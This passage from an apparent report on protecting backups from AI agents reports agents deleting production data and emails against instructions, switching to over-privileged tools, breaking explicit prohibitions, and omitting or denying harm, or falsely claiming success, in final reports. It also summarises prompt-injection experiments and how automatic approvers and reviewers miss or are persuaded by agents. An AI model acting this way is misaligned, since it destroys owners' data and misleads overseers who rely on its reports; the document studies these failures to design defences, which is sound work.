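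*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), a later rerun of the scenarios, explains that their ordinary tools each return a temporary error on the first call, for example that the personnel system is down for maintenance, and work on the second. An agent that responds to the error by switching to a stronger tool has taken on extra authority when it only needed to try again. Choosing the stronger tool doesn't destroy anything, but it increases the damage that the next mistake can do.

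### No job to lose

An employee who destroys a company's data may face dismissal or prosecution, which is a reason to pause before running an irreversible command. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent "has no fear of audit", and conclude that its owner has to enforce limits instead of relying on the agent to respect them. Their conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Fear of punishment also doesn't stop people from making honest mistakes, and most of the incidents that caused real harm look more like mistakes than malice.

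Developers train agents to be cautious, which replaces some of the missing restraint. When Wang and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents in a reconstruction of the Replit incident, both asked for permission because of the code freeze. But this caution depends on the agent recognizing that the command is dangerous. An employee who knows that losing customer data could end their career has a general reason to check, even when nothing on the screen looks dangerous.

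Automated agents also weaken accountability after the event. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and one of the GPT-5.6 models did so in 18 of 49. Some of these agents may not have noticed the damage, so the numbers do not measure dishonesty. Either way, the owner stays uninformed, and a deletion delay may run out without the owner noticing.

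### Tasks that finish with harm

A company that judges its agents by whether they finish their work will miss most unsafe behaviour, according to *AgentS4D*, the largest of these experiments. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) made 328 risky cases from 76 office tasks. In each case, a simulated attacker placed a harmful instruction in one location, such as an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. They ran every case once on each of 20 combinations of model and agent software, for a total of 6,560 trials.

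In 4,461 trials (68.0 per cent), the agent did something that Zhou and colleagues had defined in advance as unsafe. It also completed the task in 4,344 of those trials, so only 117 unsafe trials would have looked like failures.

The 68 per cent comes from tests in which every case contained an attack, so it is not the chance that an agent will do harm on an ordinary working day. A trial could count as unsafe even if the agent only attempted a forbidden action. Destructive action was one of nine kinds of harm, which also included leaking data. Jarmak cautions that the results do not establish how often such incidents happen in production.

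*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with no attacker. An agent received 45 computer tasks with harmless instructions, each set up so that a careless approach would cause damage but a safe one was available. The agent completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks safely and 37.8 per cent unsafely. The best automatic check in the study reduced the unsafe share to 33.3 per cent. The experiment is closer to the situation at PocketOS, but 45 tasks built around hidden dangers cannot show how often agents act unsafely in everyday work either.

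### Written instructions as a safeguard

Many owners try to control an agent by telling it what not to do, but an agent can break such a rule, as the Replit agent did. An agent can also lose an instruction during a long session. One user told an assistant called OpenClaw only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

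*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested three language models with a prompt that required approval for dangerous operations. The models permitted 78.1 per cent of those operations.

Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of written warning. For each of the five models, they took 7 to 11 rebuilt incidents in which it had usually caused harm and changed one thing at a time:

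| Change | Share of sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of the same length that does not mention the danger | 83–98% |
| The existing rule, repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A note that states the dangerous fact | 58–82% |
| A note that states the fact and its consequence | 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
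| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

Repeating a rule helped little, but adding a specific warning after each tool's output, such as one saying that running the tests would erase the production database, helped much more. But whoever writes the warning must already know about the danger. At PocketOS, Crane did not know that his token could delete a volume, so he could not have warned the agent.

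The agents' own text suggests that general rules about destructive commands are weak because an agent has no reason to apply them to a command it does not recognise as destructive. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already received information that showed the danger, but it never named the danger before acting.

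Agents can also break a prohibition whose meaning is plain. One version of the message-board test explicitly prohibited contacting other agents, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That version also contained a sentence about scoring, which may have pushed them to finish the task.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

If agents cause harm because they misjudge a situation, models with better judgement should cause less of it. There is some evidence for this:

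- Of the 108 incidents and variants that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, 23 caused harm only with older or weaker models. One was the transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet by mistake.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 per cent of sessions on 63 of the rebuilt cases, while the five other models ranged from 15 to 35 per cent on the same cases. It no longer repeated the deletion of iCloud files. It could not be compared on 30 further cases because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.
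- Two commercial coding agents caused no harm in nine of ten rebuilt cases of destructive action. In the tenth, the iCloud case, both deleted the files every time.

Across all 108 rebuilt cases, however, the five main models still caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with at most 1 per cent in the controls. Differences between the models explained only 2 per cent of the variation in harm, while differences between the cases explained 75 per cent. On this evidence, an owner can reduce the danger more by changing what the agent works with than by switching from one current model to another. The evidence is weaker for future models, because all five were current and may share the same weaknesses.

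The risk also depends on how many tasks an agent performs, as well as its error rate per task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gives an agent 20 tasks a day and the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the database in each. Over a year of 7,300 tasks, the chance of at least one loss is about 52 per cent. A new model is a tenth as likely to destroy the database in each task, so the company gives it 500 tasks a day. Over a year of 182,500 tasks, the chance of at least one loss rises to about 84 per cent.

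If the agent's credential also covers the backups, any one of those errors could destroy them as well.

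## Applying the separation to an automated agent

Jarmak's rule for agents is that no credential the agent can use may allow it to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten its retention period. The agent's normal process for getting extra privileges must not grant those powers either. The rule should also cover destroying the backups' encryption keys.

The rule applies to every credential the agent can reach, including those nobody meant it to have. It also covers the indirect ways to gain further rights described earlier, such as editing an access policy. The owner has to trace these for the agent as for any other user.

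The agent may read the backup status, including when the last copy succeeded and how the last restore test went. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year of using agents, which found that agents that could see too little made decisions from partial information, while broad permissions let small mistakes cause great damage. An agent can therefore have broad read access but only limited permission to make changes. But it might repeat anything it reads in its output, so giving it a status page is safer than giving it access to the backups themselves.

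No experiment has compared companies that follow this rule with companies that don't. Jarmak's only direct evidence is two accounts by practitioners. The stronger argument for the rule is that a backup doesn't protect against misuse of a credential that can also delete the backup.

### A design for a small company

Suppose a booking company has two technical staff, Lena and Omar, and a coding agent. The company uses a managed database, meaning a cloud provider runs the software and the company controls it through a management interface. Every night a job copies the data to a second cloud account, where a lock that nobody can lift protects each copy for 30 days.

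| Identity | What it can do | Where its credential is |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Read code, production logs and backup status; change the test database | On the agent's own virtual machine, with a new token for each task |
| Change runner, a small program | Run one approved script on the production database | In a deployment service that the agent cannot log in to |
| Backup job | Read production data and add copies to the store | In the second account |
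| Lena | Manage production and approve changes | On her laptop, with a hardware login key |
| Omar | Manage the second account, its retention periods and its keys | On a device he never uses for production |

When the agent wants to add a column for customers' phone numbers, the change goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a script and tries it on the test database.
2. It sends the runner a request that names the database, the script and the expected effect.
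3. The runner computes a hash of the script, a short code that changes if anyone edits the script, and shows Lena the script and the effect.
4. Lena approves, and the runner receives a credential that can change tables in that one database for ten minutes.
5. The runner checks that the hash still matches, runs the script once and gives up the credential.
6. It reads the new table structure and the number of rows back from the database, and records them where the agent cannot edit them.

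The agent never holds the credential that changes production. The hash stops it from getting approval for a harmless script and then running a different one. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for running agents that uses the same safeguard. One of the program's principles is that no party that can write an action may also authorise it. When a person approves a build file, the approval applies to the exact bytes they read, so any later edit cancels it.

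The runner's code has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. Otherwise the agent could remove the check in step 5, much as Ana could reach the backups by editing the build server's scripts.

A script that can change a table can also destroy the data in it, and Lena may overlook the line that does so. If she does, the company loses only the bookings made since the last nightly copy, because neither she nor the runner can delete the copies.

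### When the agent finds a stray token

Suppose the agent gets a login error and finds an old token for the provider's management interface in a file, as happened at PocketOS. The company has several chances to prevent a disaster:

- The agent's virtual machine holds only the project's files, so it does not contain the tokens in Lena's personal folders.
- A firewall outside the machine lets it contact only the code store, the test database, the runner and the pages it needs to read. A request to the management interface never arrives.
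- A program that checks the agent's actions may stop it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that blocks an agent from searching settings and files for other tokens after a login fails.
- If the agent uses the token anyway, the token opens the production account and has no rights in the second one.

The firewall has to be outside the agent's machine because an agent's built-in checks may fail along with the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four OpenClaw-type personal assistants, which people run on their own computers and extend with add-ons. All four enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. Someone who took control of that code through a malicious message could presumably bypass the limits.

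The separate account is the most reliable of the four measures because it still protects the copies if the other three fail. It works only if nobody leaves a token for that account on a production or development machine. Lena should also cancel any stray token that turns up, since programs other than agents could find and use it.

### Platforms with coarse tokens

Some platforms issue only tokens that can do nearly everything. Others offer narrow ones, but people choose broad ones because their tasks vary. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores source code, with an older type of token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can access. It needs two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would suit that task, but the next task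 might be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

An agent told to avoid a dangerous command option can still use it. Blocking the whole command-line tool also stops the agent from reading harmless information. Jarmak instead suggests putting a small service in front of the platform, running the agent in a disposable environment, or requiring a person to carry out destructive operations.

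A small program between the agent and Railway would have suited PocketOS. It could have held the Railway account token and accepted only two requests, "add this domain" and "remove this domain", so the agent could manage domains but not delete data. The program must reject every other request, or it becomes a confused deputy, which is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The token itself would still allow deletions, so the backups should be in an account that it does not cover.

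Abdelwahab describes a Railway feature that collects changes into a list for someone to review, and applies nothing until that person deploys them. This protects only against an agent whose credentials cannot bypass the review. The agent at PocketOS called the management interface directly, so the feature did not stop it.

### An agent that restores data

Companies are most tempted to let an agent act alone when an outage happens at night. Suppose the booking database stops responding at 02:00 and the newest backup is from 23:00. If the agent restores that backup over the live database, it erases three hours of bookings, and if the database was only overloaded, the restore was unnecessary.

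The agent can do most of the work without overwriting anything by restoring into an isolated environment, as described earlier. This requires permission to read the backups and create databases. Read access exposes every customer's record, so the company should enable it only when a monitoring system outside the agent's control reports an outage.

Someone other than the agent should decide whether to move customers to the restored database. Lena can approve the move from her phone once the agent reports that the copy works. If the company cannot wait for her, a fixed rule could allow the move after the monitor has had no response for 15 minutes, provided the old database stays untouched for a week. Staff could then reverse a mistaken move, although they would have to merge the bookings made in the meantime.

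The agent may also crash during a recovery. Jarmak points out that an outside system can carry out an agent's request before the agent records that the request was completed. If the agent crashes in between, its replacement sees an unfinished task and starts again. For example, the first agent might restore the 23:00 backup and move customers to the restored database at 03:00. If its replacement restores the same backup and moves customers again at 05:00, bookings made in those two hours disappear from the site. To prevent this, each recovery should have its own number, and the system that moves customers should refuse a second move under the same number. The replacement should also check which database is live before doing anything.

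### An agent that prunes old backups

An agent with the right to delete backups breaks Jarmak's rule even if deleting them is its job. The store can delete ordinary copies on a schedule without an agent. An agent is more useful for copies no schedule covers, such as those staff made by hand before an upgrade two years ago, because someone has to work out whether anyone still needs them.

The company can let the agent nominate copies for deletion:

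1. The agent marks a copy and gives a reason.
2. The store refuses if the copy is under a lock or belongs to a protected set, for example the last 30 daily copies and the last 12 monthly ones.
3. Omar receives one list a week, with dates and sizes, and crosses out any copy he wants to keep.
4. The store hides the rest and erases them after 14 days.

If the company dropped step 3 and relied on the 14 days, the agent could destroy every unprotected copy without a person's agreement, so the graph would need an arrow from the agent to that outcome. The delay only gives staff time to notice. A weekly limit on erasures would reduce the damage. Suppose the store holds 200 unprotected copies and erases at most five a week after a two-week delay. If the agent wrongly nominates all of them and nobody notices for six weeks, the store erases 20 copies in the four weeks after the delay, instead of all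 200.

| Right | Restore agent | Pruning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read backup status | Yes | Yes |
| Read the backups | During an outage only | No |
| Create a new database | Yes | No |
| Move customers to another database | No; Lena or a fixed rule | No |
| Overwrite or delete live data | No | No |
| Nominate a copy for deletion | No | Yes, outside the protected set |
| Delete a copy | No | No; the store, after Omar's approval and a delay |
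| Change retention or destroy keys | No; Omar | No; Omar |

One general-purpose agent might clean up production volumes in the morning and backups in the afternoon, or do the two jobs on different days. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving such an agent extra rights only for a limited time, with each right using up part of a budget. The organisation also lists combinations of powers that no agent may have. A power stays on the agent's record for the whole session, even after the right that gave it has expired.

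If *P* is a forbidden combination and Π is the set of powers on the record, closeness to the limit is

φ = |*P* ∩ Π| ÷ |*P*|,

and the price of further rights is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − φ). Take *P* to be "delete production" and "delete backups". Once the agent has held the first, φ is ½ and extra rights cost twice as much. The second would raise φ to 1, so the system refuses it at any price. This closes the gap that let Bob, in Li and colleagues' example, collect two exclusive permissions one after the other. The agent cannot clear its record by asking for a new session, because only its owner can start one. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal.

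### People as approvers

People approve almost every permission request an agent makes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, close to the 93 per cent that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

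Anthropic gave the same commands to a language model that it uses as an automatic approver, and the model blocked 89 per cent. The published counts also make it possible to work out how far the two kinds of approver made the same mistakes:

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

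If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the model's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the model allowed, but they refused six. The commands that the model missed were also harder for people to spot, so having a tester check after the model would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic sells the product that uses this model. The testers had no data of their own at stake, so Lena would probably be more careful than they were when reading a request to change her company's database. But the decline over a session is still a good reason not to ask her 50 times a day.

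Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. They may have rejected many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they had evidently read them. Jarmak recommends asking users to approve whole decisions, such as a deployment to one service, instead of every command, while keeping deletion as a separate decision. In the design above, Omar sees one list a week.

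Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn the safeguard off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled.

### Models and fixed rules as approvers

A model does not get tired, but it makes other mistakes. Anthropic tested its automatic approver on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the approver let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The approver also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

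In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Omar could make a similar mistake if a list said only "old backups".

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the approver so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. L3M's reviewer instead reads the agent's reason, and if the reviewer objects, the agent may defend the request. Eisenach and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review commands from Claude Opus 5. When the first verdict went against the agent, about nine in ten second rounds ended in its favour. The experiment does not show whether the agent had good reasons or was just persuasive. About 6 per cent of reviewed commands ended with the agent choosing a safer tool, a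 benefit that a plain yes or no cannot provide.

A reviewer that uses a different model is still not fully independent of the agent it reviews. Jarmak warns that a separate reviewer may share the first agent's training biases or receive the same misleading documents. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues reconstructed, harm depended far more on the case than on the model, which suggests that current models often fail in the same situations. This evidence does not measure how often two models make the same error about the same request.

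A fixed rule does not rely on judgement, which could be corrupted. In the pruning example, the store blocks the deletion of a protected copy whatever reason the agent gives. But the store has no way to determine whether an unprotected copy is the only record of something important.

| Approver | Main strength | Main weakness | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | May know what the data is for | Stops reading after many prompts | Rare, large or irreversible changes |
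| Different model | Checks every request without tiring | May share the agent's errors | Everyday commands that staff can undo |
| Same model, same information | As above | Likely to repeat the agent's mistake | A first check only |
| Fixed rule | Nobody can persuade it | Knows nothing beyond its conditions | Protecting recent backups and keys |

Two agents should not approve each other's requests. If both read the same web page or the same incorrect note in a project file, one instruction can produce both the request and the approval. Li and colleagues' formal rule would count the agents as two users, but one person can often edit both agents' instructions. To protect backups, it is safer to count all agents that one person can control as a single party. L3M lets an agent give rights to agents it creates but never to itself, and its reviewing model has no tools to act with.

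Anthropic made its automatic approver the default for many customers in August 2026. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### The agent's own logs and checkpoints

An agent's log and checkpoints are part of its recovery plane. The log shows what the agent did, and a checkpoint is a saved state that staff can use to undo or resume its work. If the agent can delete them, a single error can both damage the files and remove the means of repairing them. A coding agent has this problem if it keeps its undo history in a project folder it has permission to delete, as PocketOS did with its volume and its backups.

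L3M keeps these records out of the agent's reach. The surrounding program writes the log, and the agent can read it only through tools. Before the agent changes a file, the program saves the old contents so that a person can restore them. Restoring them cannot undo anything that has left the machine, such as a request to a cloud provider to delete a database. The old contents also disappear eventually, when the storage system deletes data that nothing refers to.

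Other systems can let the agent write notes and checkpoints, as long as nobody treats them as proof that the work was done. Jarmak retells one practitioner's story of an agent that resumed an interrupted task. It found a nearly complete checklist and no unfinished edits, ticked the remaining boxes and reported success, but neither the first attempt nor the second had changed anything. Staff should check the actual files and, for a cloud service, the provider's own record of requests. Wang and colleagues give another reason to check, having found that agents often leave damage they caused out of their final report.

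The booking company can send its logs to the second account with a credential that can only add entries. It should also restrict who can read the logs, since a log of an agent's commands may contain passwords. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add that a record should connect each important action to the person who delegated it. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably made this connection, kept the agent within what that person delegated, and let the person contest the result.

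### Testing in both directions

A test of the agent's rights should show that the permitted action works, that a forbidden action fails, and that similar destructive actions fail too. Jarmak requires all three because an agent can pass one check and still have a fault that another would catch. Lena's approved script might run correctly even though the runner also has the right to delete the whole database, and the restore agent might be unable to overwrite live data only because it cannot restore anything.

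| Identity | Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Add a column to the production database | Refused |
| Coding agent | Read the time of the last backup | Works |
| Change runner, after approval | Run the approved script | Works |
| Change runner, after approval | Run an edited script; delete the database; delete a backup | All refused |
| Restore agent, in a test outage | Copy a backup into a new database | Works |
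| Restore agent, in a test outage | Overwrite the live database; shorten retention | Both refused |
| Pruning agent | Nominate a two-year-old manual copy | Works |
| Pruning agent | Nominate last night's copy | Refused |

The refusal must come from the database, the store or the provider, because an agent that declines to delete a backup today may agree tomorrow. The tester should therefore send the request directly, using the agent's credential. If the request succeeds, it will destroy something, so the tester should aim it at a dummy database or backup with the same settings as the real one.

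Jarmak advises repeating the tests after any change to a role, a token's scope, a tool or a route by which one identity can act through another. The tests cover only the actions someone thought to try. The search for paths can find others, and each path it finds suggests another test.

### What narrow permissions cost

An owner could give an agent only the rights each task needs, but would have to predict what those are. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Noyan weighted 15 permissions by risk, counting the riskiest three times as much as the safest. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that read each task description and chose the permissions raised the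 reduction to 84.4 per cent.

The model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of the test tasks. At 20 tasks a day, the agent would get stuck about four times, and someone would have to approve more permissions. Noyan had set a limit of 10 per cent before the experiment, and the small model exceeded it at every setting. The 84.4 per cent also counts permissions that the model withheld by mistake. An attacker who can alter the task description could make the model grant too much.

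Noyan also tried fixed bans on certain combinations of permissions. When the model was not operating, the bans removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the exposure in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of their legitimate tasks. A ban on deleting both production and backups should block a much smaller share, because few tasks need both.

Eisenach and colleagues measured how limiting an agent's tools affected the number of tasks it solved. They had Claude Opus 5 attempt 37 programming tasks three times each. It solved 41.7 per cent of the tasks with a general command line and 27.0 per cent with only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Letting it use the command line under another model's review made no clear difference to the number solved, but added a median of 8.6 seconds to each reviewed command.

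These drawbacks come from restricting everything an agent does. A coding agent seldom has reason to delete a backup, so a company can remove that permission and leave its others unchanged.

### Official guidance on agents

Government advice on agents consistently recommends least privilege. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce the limit through authentication and authorisation. In a draft, the country's Cyber Security Agency advises tailoring rights to each agent and limiting them to what is strictly necessary. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology goes further and tells organisations not to run agents with administrator privileges.

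OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends checking an agent's access before each use of a tool, limiting how often it can call tools, and watching for attempts to get round the limits. A limit on calls would not have protected PocketOS, where one request did the damage. NIST and its centre for AI standards suggest different levels of trust for agents in different settings.

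Least privilege would let one agent delete both old volumes and old backups if its job included both, as with the lone infrastructure administrator described earlier. The Chinese ban on administrator privileges might not prevent this either, because an ordinary account can hold both of these narrow deletion rights.

The Essential Eight's limits on which accounts may delete backups would also apply to an agent's account, which covers part of the gap. A company that relies on NIST's AC-5 for the rest should name its agents in the list of duties it separates and record who can edit each agent's instructions.
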